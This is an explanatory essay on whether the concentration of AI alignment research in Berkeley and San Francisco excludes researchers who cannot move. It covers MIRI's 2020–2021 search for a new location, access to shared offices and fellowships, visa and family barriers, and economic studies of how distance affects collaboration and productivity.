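# Does the concentration of AI alignment research in the Bay Area shut out academics who cannot move?

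## Where alignment research is done and who cannot move there

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and public policy. Alignment researchers run experiments on trained models, study the computations inside them, and work on the theory of what would keep a very capable system reliable. Most of this work requires only a computer and rented processing power, so it could be done almost anywhere. But many of the people who do it full time work in or near Berkeley and San Francisco, and they share much of what they know in conversation long before it is published.

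Critics say the concentration of alignment research in the Bay Area shuts out capable researchers who cannot move to California, especially academics with permanent posts elsewhere. Defenders say people work faster side by side and some findings are too sensitive to circulate. The dispute is partly about how much of the work has to be done in person. Relocation means moving one's residence for several months or longer. Co-location means working in the same building or neighbourhood as one's collaborators, and it can be temporary, such as a few days at a conference or a few weeks on a research visit. A hub is a city or district where many alignment researchers, offices and funders are close together.

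### How the Bay Area became the main hub

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the field's oldest organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005. It moved for closer contact with donors and a better chance of finding staff and collaborators, according to its own notice, quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*. Within a year of the move, the investor Peter Thiel was matching gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and in May 2006 it held its first public conference, the Singularity Summit, at Stanford. It began a visiting fellows programme in 2009, and when GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff, the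 fellows were receiving room and board on site.

Funders also moved to the Bay Area. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, completed its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Now called Coefficient Giving, it remains a major funder of AI safety. Stuart Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. OpenAI and Anthropic both set up in San Francisco.

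The AI companies have made it more useful for researchers to be nearby. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that OpenAI and DeepMind were fairly welcoming to basic research before ChatGPT, but the most important components of leading language models now come mostly from industry. Academics who want to know how those systems work increasingly need to know someone who works at one of the companies.

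People in the community have argued since at least 2016 about whether moving to the Bay Area is good for those who do it. According to complaints collected on the AI Alignment Forum, some newcomers found that everyone wanted time with the same few well-connected people, and that there was a lot of loneliness around them. MIRI spent part of 2020 and 2021 looking for a place to move outside the Bay.

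### Today's hubs, and the missing count

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* puts most of the field's talent in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with smaller groups in Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. This is one observer's judgement, and there is no reliable count of alignment researchers by city.

The closest available figures on where alignment researchers work are counts of staff by organisation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The largest technical organisation it lists is the UK government's AI Security Institute in London, with 50 staff, followed by Anthropic with 40. A commenter from CHAI objected that the list gave his centre 10 people when he would count 18, left out many Chinese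 groups, and missed university researchers who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers. The last omission matters here because the dispute is about whether those researchers are excluded. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who tried to map the whole field for the training organisation MATS in spring 2026, describes other problems with staff lists, including that some people appear on several and contractors appear on none.

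Publication records show less concentration in the Bay Area. *AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's tally of English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, reports that 21% of safety papers had an author at an American organisation, 12% at a Chinese one and 5% at a German one. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from the Observatory, lists the largest producers as Google, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which is in Pittsburgh. These figures cover far more than alignment, but they limit the claim of concentration, which fits the dedicated organisations, their funders and their unpublished discussions much better than it fits published safety research as a whole.

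### Shared offices and who gets in

Within the Bay Area, people meet in large part through a handful of shared offices. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, opened one in Berkeley in August 2021 and closed it in March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) estimates that 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

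Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, closed the office mainly because he had lost confidence in the wider movement it served, but he also had regrets about its admission policy. He wrote that he had given in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward. Living in Berkeley therefore did not guarantee entry. He also wrote that the office had probably helped entrench a social hierarchy. Even he, a founder, worried about being left out of some inner circle.

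Other offices have taken up the role. FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 members and invited anyone working on AI safety to apply. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* describes the seven-building events campus that Lightcone now runs and rents to outsiders. The largest office is Constellation, also in Berkeley. According to its job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*, more than 200 people from dozens of organisations use the office each week, and it receives hundreds of shorter visits a year. Constellation offers ongoing access to "select individuals and teams".

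Researchers from elsewhere usually come to the Bay Area on a fellowship. Constellation's 2026 *Visiting Fellowship* lasts three to six months in Berkeley, generally with at least three days a week in the office, and has no remote option. It covers housing, travel and weekday meals but provides no stipend, though Constellation may help fellows who need funding find it. Applicants should already be working full time on AI safety or something close to it, which a professor with a teaching load may manage only while on leave. Newer researchers can apply for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, which is also in person, lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month.

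### What a resident gets

Some of what circulates in these places is tacit knowledge, the know-how and judgement that people pass on in person and seldom write down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) rests on 17 interviews because many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with knowledge about training and recruiting. People had not written the useful parts down, or had put them in unpublished documents that they shared at conferences. Conferences are temporary, so at least some of this knowledge spreads without anyone having to relocate.

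Researchers outside the Bay Area could read drafts and early results in a shared document, but they are not on the author's list of readers. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* attributes private sharing less to secrecy than to writers feeling safe among readers they have chosen, and people tend to choose readers they know. Bay Area residents also meet authors at lunch, where they may hear about failed experiments that nobody will write up.

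Personal connections also matter in hiring. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said they learned more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to professors' letters, since every professor praises their students. Employers said they rely on direct experience and endorsements because they have too few senior people to supervise new staff, and a bad hire would do too much harm. The interviews yielded impressions rather than statistics, and a trusted colleague need not live nearby. But someone who has never worked with anyone in the field will struggle to get such an endorsement.

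Funders have worked in the same offices as researchers. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* describes a period when Redwood Research, a Berkeley alignment nonprofit, ran Constellation, where many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked. Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder. According to the critique, Redwood hired almost exclusively from effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible that supplied much of the field's early money and staff.

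It is harder to say how much all this helps a person's research. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops in Berkeley, reported in 2017 that moving to the Bay because of its workshops was among the strongest predictors of a participant's gain in expected impact. But the people who moved were presumably the keenest to begin with, and the centre was assessing its own programme. Ben Pace, Habryka's colleague at Lightcone, thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations in its office, except between people who already had a long history together.

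### Four groups who stay where they are

Tenure is tied to one university, where a professor teaches, supervises doctoral students and often runs a laboratory. Professors can take leave for a semester or a year at a time, usually years apart. Those who resign to move give up a permanent post that is very hard to get back. Shorter stays are possible, and the testimonials on Constellation's website include one from the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine.

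When researchers with families move, a partner needs work in the same place, which academics call the two-body problem, and children have to change schools. An ageing parent may need someone close by. Family can also draw people to the Bay Area. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute announces a return there for family reasons.

People who need a US visa must first find a sponsor. An employer must petition for the H-1B, the main work visa for specialised occupations. The J-1, an exchange visa for research visits and fellowships, requires an approved host programme. An independent researcher with a grant may therefore qualify for neither. Getting visas can take a long time even for an established organisation. 80,000 Hours, a British careers charity, announced its move to the Bay in May 2016 but did not have visas for its whole team until April 2017.

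Scholars in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) often face those visa rules with less money, because a local salary does not go far in California. They also tend to have fewer colleagues nearby who work on alignment and could vouch for them. A Kenyan lecturer with a permanent post and two children belongs to all four groups.

### Two complaints and three tests

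People in this debate often conflate two complaints, that concentrating alignment research in the Bay Area is unfair to the people it leaves out and that the field loses their work. Either can be true without the other. If an equally good researcher replaces someone who could not get a visa, the field may lose nothing, but the person turned away still has a grievance. A brilliant professor who prefers to live in Ohio has no grievance, though the field is poorer if it never hears from her.

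*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that relying on people to relocate shrinks the pool of mid-career recruits, and that too much concentration encourages groupthink. MATS Research found that employers lack people with experience supervising junior researchers, which gives the first argument some support. Established academics have spent years doing this, though their experience may not carry over to alignment.

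The kind of obstacle also matters. A formal bar is a rule or decision that keeps someone out, such as a visa refusal or a programme's ban on remote participation. A practical bar exists when no rule keeps a person out, but they could take part only by giving up something that nobody could reasonably ask them to, such as a tenured post or the care of a child. Other obstacles are expenses or inconveniences that the person can bear or somebody else can cover. Free housing in Berkeley removes an expense, but it doesn't help a professor who has to teach every week at a university elsewhere.

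Three tests help to decide when leaving people out is unfair.

- Relevance: does the burden track something irrelevant to research ability? A passport and a spouse's job have no bearing on whether a proof is correct. Willingness to move may show commitment, but it also shows who is young, single and free to travel.
- Alternatives: is there a cheap way to include the person? Sending a draft to ten more readers costs almost nothing. Opening another office like Lightcone's would cost over a million dollars a year.
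- Necessity: does the benefit of concentration need the exclusion? Colleagues who talk over lunch lose little if someone abroad reads the notes afterwards. A circle that people trust because it is small would lose something by growing.

A burden can have nothing to do with ability and still be nobody's fault, if there is no easy remedy and the benefit depends on keeping the group small or in one place. The case for calling it unfair is strongest when an easy remedy goes unused and the people inside would lose nothing by adopting it.

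### The case for staying together

Defenders of the hub rely mainly on arguments about speed and confidentiality. The argument about speed is that people produce more when many others in their field work nearby, which economists call an agglomeration effect. Constellation says that its office, unlike a conference, is open all year, so relationships and conversations have time to develop and lead to trust and collaboration. If the gain is large, spreading people out could slow the whole field. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, which argues for dispersal, accepts that drawing people away from the main centres might do net harm even if it helped those who cannot move.

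Confidentiality is a concern because some alignment work describes dangerous capabilities or draws on unpublished methods that could help someone build more powerful systems. Researchers already share such material through informal networks, but *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* notes that these networks are hard to expand safely. Defenders of the concentration therefore argue that the group has to stay small, and that it is easiest to judge whom to include when people see each other every day.

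## MIRI's search for a new location, 2020–2021

MIRI, whose arrival in 2005 helped start the Bay Area hub, came close to leaving it in 2021. When the COVID-19 pandemic made its Berkeley office unusable in March 2020, MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived and worked together in quarantine groups. By autumn it was considering leaving Berkeley permanently. Its staff, their friends and many strangers discussed the idea on LessWrong for months and explained what they thought they gained from living near one another.

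### A year in the countryside

Many of the researchers found surprisingly large benefits in living somewhere quiet with several colleagues, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Research felt faster because they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often. Before the pandemic, staff had noticed that small research retreats produced an unusual number of good conversations, and they hoped to build a workplace that was like a retreat every day. Their complaints about the Bay Area included its housing crisis, its government and parts of its culture.

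This is thin evidence that the countryside improved their work. Their biggest change of direction was to give up most of the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017, which its executive director, Nate Soares, said had largely failed. Dropping a failing project early is a gain, but the researchers might have dropped it in Berkeley too. They had also stayed close together, so their year supports the idea that a team works well when its members live near each other, and suggests that it may not need hundreds of like-minded people in the same city.

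MIRI's main options that autumn were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. Canada offered people alarmed by American politics in 2020 a way to leave the United States. Supporters of New Hampshire praised its quiet, low taxes and easy access to Boston's universities and airport.

### The case for staying in Berkeley

A MIRI employee who writes as mingyuan, speaking only for herself, made the fullest argument for staying. In September 2020 she had posted *The rationalist community's location problem*, inviting people to pitch their favourite alternative to Berkeley. "Rationalists" here means the people who gather around LessWrong and share its interest in clearer reasoning. They include many of MIRI's staff, but also many programmers and others who do no alignment research. Six weeks later, in *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), she recommended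 that both MIRI and the wider community stay in the Bay Area.

One of her reasons was that people could change jobs without changing cities. She and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, which she thought was possible only because so many were close together. People also found friends and partners in the community, and she expected happier people to do better work. The Bay Area's many well-paid programming jobs gave them a fallback. In a rural town where MIRI was the only employer, anyone who left the organisation would probably have to leave their friends too.

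She estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the area before the pandemic. She had counted about 30 shared houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, and assumed that each held five people and that half the community lived in such houses, which gives 380. She thought the true figure was probably higher, since the community's 2019 winter solstice celebration had sold nearly 300 tickets. The estimate is reasonable for a social circle, but it doesn't measure how many alignment researchers a newcomer could work with.

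Her best example of a chance meeting was the revival of LessWrong. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the project if he had not known another member, Vaniver, socially. Vaniver replied that the groundwork began while he lived in Austin, Texas, and flew in for reunions and solstice celebrations. Habryka then firmed up his decision to work on it around a New Year's party, after both had moved to the Bay Area. Temporary visits therefore contributed to the revival, though the example was meant to show the value of living there. Vaniver was unsure whether video calls would have been enough for the rest.

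mingyuan worried most that few people would follow MIRI. Among all the rationalists they knew, she and her housemates could think of only five who might move to rural New Hampshire. This was one household's guess about one remote place, and she was much more hopeful that people would move to a city. She recommended the Boston area if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the United States.

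### Bellingham, Peekskill and the decision to stay

By the following spring MIRI had dropped Toronto from its shortlist and was looking for a campus. In May its communications lead announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021) that MIRI was moving "with high probability". It wanted at least 20 acres, and ideally more than 50, in a calm place close to nature but within driving distance of a city. The most important criterion was whether researchers could think well there. After hundreds of hours of searching, the staff had narrowed the options to 30 parts of the United States and found promising properties near two towns.

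Bellingham, in Washington State, has about 90,000 people and lies between Seattle and Vancouver. It was lively for its size and had direct flights to Oakland, and its houses cost about 40% as much per square foot as Berkeley's. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, was just over an hour by train from New York, the big city MIRI's staff most wanted to be near. The campus sites there also needed less building work. MIRI still liked southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno, but had found no suitable property in any of them.

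The announcement gave even odds to a campus near a place like Bellingham or Peekskill and an ordinary office in a city like Reno, leaving no probability for staying in the Bay Area. Seven weeks later Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, reported that MIRI would stay unless a new reason to move arose.

Borgeson's main explanation for staying was that, after the failure of its main research programme, MIRI no longer knew what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years and did not want to pay for a move based on a guess. Bellingham had also come to seem too isolated and dark in winter. The area around Peekskill had some of the country's highest rates of Lyme disease, a tick-borne illness that can cause lasting disability. Borgeson said the public comments had been important to the decision, but he did not mention the 400 rationalists or the five who might follow.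 MIRI also planned to put less emphasis on its Berkeley office over the next year and expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

### Partners, children and visas

The commenters' main objection to Bellingham and Peekskill was that MIRI would struggle to hire. One, who worked for Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from major cities. People with working partners seemed most likely to turn MIRI down, since two suitable jobs are easier to find in a large metropolitan area. A student in Bellingham confirmed that most people who left the town did so because they couldn't find work. Others thought remote jobs, or living in New York and commuting to Peekskill, would reduce this problem.

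The same difficulty already keeps people out of Berkeley. The commenters were thinking mostly of couples in which both partners are free to look for work. A large job market helps those couples much more than it helps a couple who both have permanent posts in Pittsburgh.

Parents wanted help with childcare. One in Brooklyn said that the only thing that might persuade them to leave within a year or two was a group of families who shared babysitting and home schooling. A Berkeley resident considering a return to the Midwest said that grandparents provide a lot of free childcare, and wanted any new hub to offer something similar.

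Some commenters feared that a rural campus would make MIRI insular, because the people with the strongest friendships outside it would be the first to drop out. In the earlier discussion, though, one Berkeley resident had said that life there was already insular and that they felt unable to speak freely with anyone but other rationalists.

Visas came up mainly as a reason to stay in the United States. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan worried that many members couldn't follow MIRI to Canada, and apologised for taking an American point of view, since so many of them were already in the United States. When somebody suggested Scotland, another commenter replied that British immigration law made it much less viable, and added that any location would exclude most of the world. That is true, but each country excludes different people, so it is no argument for choosing the United States.

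Vaniver described a trade-off in which concentration helps a community get work done and dispersion helps it recruit. Getting work done would be easier with every organisation in one place, while recruiting would benefit from a healthy group near every major university and organisations that publish enough for newcomers to catch up. *One hub or many* favours dispersion. It doesn't ask anyone to leave Berkeley, but urges the community to stop encouraging people to move there and to give those who leave a happy farewell.

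### Why a costly hub can last

Mingyuan suspected that she disliked living in the Bay Area more than the average rationalist there did, and she probably would have moved the whole community to Oxford if she could have done it by magic. Her recommendation that everyone stay is consistent with that preference because the community faced what economists call a coordination problem. Each person does best by living near the others, so nobody wants to move first, even if they would all be happier somewhere else.

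Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 researchers live in an expensive city and each gains $100 a year from every other researcher there. Living there costs $30,000 a year, compared with $15,000 in a cheaper city that is otherwise just as good. In the expensive city, each researcher gains $39,900 from 399 colleagues and comes out $9,900 ahead after living costs. If all 400 moved, each would come out $24,900 ahead. But someone who moved alone would lose every colleague and end up $15,000 behind.

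| Researchers in the cheaper city | Yearly result for each of them | Result for one who goes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$15,000 | $9,900 |
| 33 | −$11,800 | $6,700 |
| 126 | −$2,500 | −$2,600 |
| 400 | $24,900 | −$30,000 |

Moving makes people better off only once at least 126 have gone. MIRI had about 28 staff in 2021, and mingyuan's five followers would bring the group to 33. In the example, each of the 33 would be $18,500 better off back in the expensive city. The people they left behind would also be worse off, because they would have fewer colleagues and pay the same rent.

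In reality, some colleagues matter more than others. A group whose members mainly need one another can leave much more easily than the example suggests, and MIRI's researchers had come to think they were such a group. A large employer or funder could also draw many people after it. Vaniver noted that 80,000 Hours had left the Bay Area for another hub and seemed to be doing well there, so a hub might also shrink one organisation at a time.

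People could also promise to move only if enough others do. One participant in the 2020 discussion wanted to copy the Free State Project, in which libertarians pledged to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 of them had signed, and suggested a threshold of perhaps 50 for the rationalists. The pandemic made this more realistic than usual, because many people had already given up their leases or left town. *Where would we set up the next EA hubs* (2022) points to the many effective altruists who had recently moved temporarily to the Bahamas, and concludes that many will move if the result justifies it.

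### Whose interests counted

Most of the debate was about where people already in the community would be willing to move. One commenter advised MIRI to hold a vote among the researchers it wanted to bring and the other rationalists those researchers wanted to be near. That vote would have excluded everyone the Berkeley location had already kept away. MIRI hoped to meet and recruit people wherever it settled, and several of its 30 candidate locations were university towns, including Ann Arbor and Urbana-Champaign. But hardly anyone asked whether professors in those towns who could never have joined MIRI in Berkeley might join if it moved nearby.

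A resident of Fort Collins, Colorado, argued that most people there liked the city too much to leave, so the chance to do important work without moving would be very attractive. Someone from outside the United States had been thinking of moving to the Bay Area for a while, but housing and the difficulty of immigrating had stopped them. They said they would quite like to join MIRI in Bellingham or Peekskill. Housing would have been cheaper for them in either place, but they would still have needed a visa.

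Vaniver had a sense that most of the good people were already in the United States or could get there, but he wondered whether he thought so only because those were the people he knew. Only two of the six members of LessWrong's core team were American, and the others had come on visas. That might mean visas were not much of an obstacle, or that an organisation based in Oxford would have attracted even more people like them. The team's make-up can't show which is true, because it includes only people who got in.

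In the example of the two cities, suppose that 100 more researchers live in the cheaper city and cannot leave it. If all 400 residents of the expensive city joined them, each would come out $34,900 ahead instead of $24,900, and moving would start to pay after 76 people had gone instead of 126. Some of the 400 might be unable to move, which would count against relocating. But a community that asks only its present members will notice these losses and overlook the researchers it would gain.

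### The East Coast proposal

In 2022 the argument resumed among effective altruists, with a proposal that their American community should centre on the cities between Boston and Washington. It was aimed mainly at people starting new organisations, programmes and events, with the caveat that groups working on AI safety might be best placed where they were. According to the proposal, the East Coast had more leading universities and was the natural home for work on biosecurity and government policy. Boston and Washington were also cheaper than the Bay Area. The proposal listed the flight from London as 8 hours to New York and 11 to San Francisco, so visitors from Europe would have a shorter journey. That is a modest advantage for an academic who can travel only during a short break in teaching. In the proposal, universities mattered mainly as places to recruit students.

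Several replies defended the Bay Area because of AI. One called the case for keeping the main hub there "totally ironclad" for anyone who thought AI was the most pressing risk, since the leading companies and the best technical recruits were nearby. Another answered that DeepMind was mostly in London and that Google and Meta had researchers in many places. Others raised the coordination problem again, saying that new organisations would lose the benefit of being close to funders and that a joint move by the large ones would take each of them weeks or months of work. One commenter recalled that MIRI had dropped its own move because the established community was too important to leave, although Borgeson had mainly blamed uncertainty about strategy.

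Some critics thought the proposal too narrow. One wanted a cheaper city, perhaps Philadelphia or Chicago, for people who had or wanted children. Another asked for hubs in more countries, particularly outside North America and Western Europe, and objected to choosing places for their elite universities. A third, who had lived in Utah, compared having a single centre to Utah's role in the Mormon church, whose members elsewhere often feel isolated and drift away.

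A commenter liked Boston's relaxed social life but doubted it would last if the city grew as busy as Berkeley. The Bay Area had a clear divide between people who could get into the best shared offices and people who could not. The commenter thought Boston had less of this hierarchy because it was less of a hub, and that growth would probably bring it. A new East Coast hub would spare some people a move across the country, but they might still have trouble getting into its offices.

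## What studies of distance show about the speed of research

Defenders of the Bay Area hub say that researchers get more done when they work near one another. Economists have tested this claim with data on French laboratories, American inventors and millions of scientific papers, and their results support part of it. People who work close together find new collaborators more easily and plan more research jointly, though some of those new collaborations can start at a short meeting. The evidence that a hub makes each member much more productive is weaker.

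Comparing people inside a hub with people outside it proves little, because ambitious researchers tend to move to hubs. The more convincing studies look at moves that researchers did not choose, or follow the same people as their distance from colleagues changes.

### Laboratories that had to move

After a 1996 report on the cancer risk from asbestos, the French government banned it from public buildings. Builders had used it heavily on the Jussieu campus in Paris, home to one of the country's leading science universities. From 1997 to 2014, a public agency moved laboratories around the campus in five waves while it removed the asbestos. The scientists often had little warning and little say over where they went, and many ended up working next to strangers.

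Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used these moves to measure how sharing a building affects research. The study covers 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010 and 35,805 pairs of laboratories. The moves put 383 pairs in the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. In a typical year, 0.4% of pairs published together. Sharing a building raised that chance by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly a 3.5-fold effect. The increase took at least two years to appear. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves, which suggests that laboratories weren't arranging to move near partners they had already chosen.

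Most of the increase came from pairs that had worked on different topics and cited different papers. When two laboratories already had similar interests, sharing a building made no clear difference, perhaps because their members went to the same conferences and read the same journals. Pairs in the same building were also 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter.

Separation did not significantly reduce collaboration. Scientists who already knew each other seem to have kept working together from different buildings, although they produced fewer highly cited papers. This is encouraging for remote research, but the average distance between two laboratories was only 170 metres, and colleagues in different buildings could still have lunch together. Catalini shows that scientists on the same campus can fail to find one another, but not whether a partnership would survive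 a move from Berkeley to Nairobi.

During the moves, laboratories lost more partners elsewhere on the campus than they gained nearby, so working more with neighbours didn't increase collaboration overall.

### Inventors in large clusters

The argument for the Bay Area is mostly about a whole region, where the effects of closeness are harder to measure. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) studied the patents of 109,846 American inventors, defining a cluster as all the inventors in one field in one city. The ten largest computer science clusters held 69% of the country's inventors in that field. According to the paper, inventors who moved to a large cluster went on to produce more and better patents.

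In the main estimate, a 1% larger cluster is associated with about 0.07% more patents per inventor. A cluster twice as large is associated with about 5% more, and a 15% gain would require a cluster about eight times as large.

Moretti used two methods to argue that large clusters caused the extra patents. The first tracked inventors before and after they moved between cities. The second used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict how a cluster would grow, so that a local subsidy could not explain the result. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title, found mistakes in both. The first did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. The code for the second calculated differences between cities instead of changes within each city over time. With these mistakes corrected, neither method shows a significant effect.

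Inventors in large clusters still produce more patents each, but it is now unclear whether cluster size is the cause. Wiebe notes that the corrected result for movers could be too low because the data record some moves wrongly. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original paper, accepted the comment, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers*, a March 2026 post on a statistics blog.

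In an appendix, Wiebe also corrected how the original paper measured citations. This reversed the finding that larger clusters produce better patents, because inventors in larger clusters now received fewer citations per patent. Large firms filing weak patents for use in lawsuits may explain this. But another correction favours hubs. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe reports that the link between cluster size and patenting is much stronger in the largest clusters. On that basis, spreading inventors evenly across the country would reduce the number of patents by about three times as much as the original paper estimated. Adjusting for the lower quality of patents from larger clusters brings the loss back to about the original estimate.

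Coefficient Giving, AI safety's main funder, hired Wiebe to extend the original paper because its grants on housing policy relied on that paper as their main evidence about technology clusters.

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, found better support for the idea that people learn from others nearby. They studied 716 local labour markets in the United States from 1977 to 2009 and defined top inventors as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. Top inventors tend to move to states with lower income taxes, so a tax rise in New Jersey may send one to California regardless of how well research there is going. Using moves predicted from taxes, they estimated that one more top inventor raised patenting among local inventors by 6%. The gain was 4% among local inventors who neither shared an employer with the newcomer nor had patented with them.

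Much of the benefit therefore reached people outside the newcomer's own circle. But the size of the effect is hard to apply to an established hub. The average area received a top inventor about once every two and a half years, while the area around Silicon Valley received about 22 a year, and it seems unlikely that each of those 22 raised everyone else's output by 6%.

Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) studies how losing good colleagues affects scientists. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best scientists, while others lost nobody. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, and found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department made them less productive, even when those colleagues were very eminent. This fits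 the Paris result that separation harmed collaboration less than new proximity helped it, but it counts against the view that scientists depend heavily on colleagues in their department.

### Remote teams and new ideas

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav ran an experiment on video calls. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and paired them at random, either face to face or by video. Because of the random assignment, the results don't depend on who chooses to work where. Each pair had to think of new products and choose one idea to submit. Pairs in the same room had more ideas, and more creative ones. Pairs on video were just as good at choosing among their ideas, and Scientific American reports that the two groups' final choices did not differ in quality. A research partnership lasts much longer than this task, and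 remote colleagues can save their most open-ended discussions for when they meet.

Lin, Frey and Wu examined real research teams in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023). They used 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents filed from 1976 to 2020. Their measure of a breakthrough is a disruption score, which rests on how later papers cite a piece of work:

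D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite its references but not the work itself. The score runs from −1 to 1. Francis Crick and James Watson's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, because later papers cited it without citing its references. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. The genome paper was important, so a low score does not mean that research was of little value.

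Among teams in a single city, 28% of papers scored above zero, compared with 22% among teams spread over more than 600 kilometres. For patents the figures were 67% and 55%. But remote teams also differ from local ones in their fields, sizes and members. When Lin and colleagues allowed for these differences and compared the same authors in both kinds of team, the figures were 20.4% and 19.5% for papers and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents, a relative drop of only 3% or 4% with distance. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average.

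In a 2022 preprint, Lin and colleagues separated the effects of distance and time zones. Before adjusting for other differences, the share of disruptive papers was 28% for local teams, 24% for remote teams within one time zone and 22% for teams across several. Someone in Europe who works with colleagues in Berkeley faces both a long flight and few shared office hours.

Distance had a larger effect on who conceived the research. Many journals ask authors to state what each of them did, and Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 of these statements. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked on site and in 51% when they worked remotely. Junior researchers saw the largest drop. In local teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however famous one of them was. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for two equally cited authors,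 but 23% if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. A little-known researcher who joins a project from abroad may end up testing somebody else's idea.

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, reached a less discouraging conclusion about recent years. They compared teams with the same members before and after one of them moved to another institution, using a sample of 12.9 million teams in eleven fields from 1961 to 2020. They counted a paper as disruptive if its disruption score was in the top tenth. Over the whole period, a team's chance of producing such a paper fell by about 2 percentage points after the team split up, from a base of roughly 10%. In the 2010s, the loss disappeared and became a gain.

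*Disrupting Science* gives better tools for working apart as the likely reason, including Zoom and Google Drive in 2012 and Slack in 2013. Distance also did less harm to teams whose members were in countries with better broadband. Carl Benedikt Frey co-wrote both this paper and the study of 20 million papers, yet the latter reports a disadvantage for remote teams in all periods. The two studies define remote teams differently, and *Disrupting Science* counts a team split between Stanford and Berkeley as distributed even though its members can easily meet. Papers from the late 2010s had also had little time to collect the citations the score depends on. The University of Oxford announced the *Disrupting Science* result under the title *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, which is too strong for such mixed evidence.

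Earlier technology also helped people outside the leading departments. In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied BITNET, a network that let American universities exchange email and files in the 1980s. Using papers from seven engineering journals, they found that universities collaborated more after joining. Middle-ranked universities benefited most, largely because they worked more with top-ranked ones, especially those nearby. Chen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that online contact adds to meeting in person rather than replacing it.

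### What a short meeting can do

If people benefit from working near each other mainly because they get to know each other, they may not have to live in the same place. Catalini describes an experiment in which Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists at one university to rooms for a 90-minute session about their research. Scientists who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

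The American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans on 29 August 2012 because of Hurricane Isaac. About 6,000 people were due the next day (Williams, 2012, *Hurricane crashes APSA conference*). Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017), in *Lost in the storm*, used the cancellation to estimate how many collaborations the meeting would have started. According to Times Higher Education, they calculated that the people due to attend would have written 624 papers together if the meeting had taken place. Those people published 548, so by this estimate the cancellation prevented 76 papers, or 12% of the expected number.

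Seventy-six papers is a modest result for a four-day meeting of 6,000 people, but conferences have other benefits. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences' impact* (2015) covers an earlier study of the same cancellation, in which two of the three economists found that conferences make other academics more likely to read a paper.

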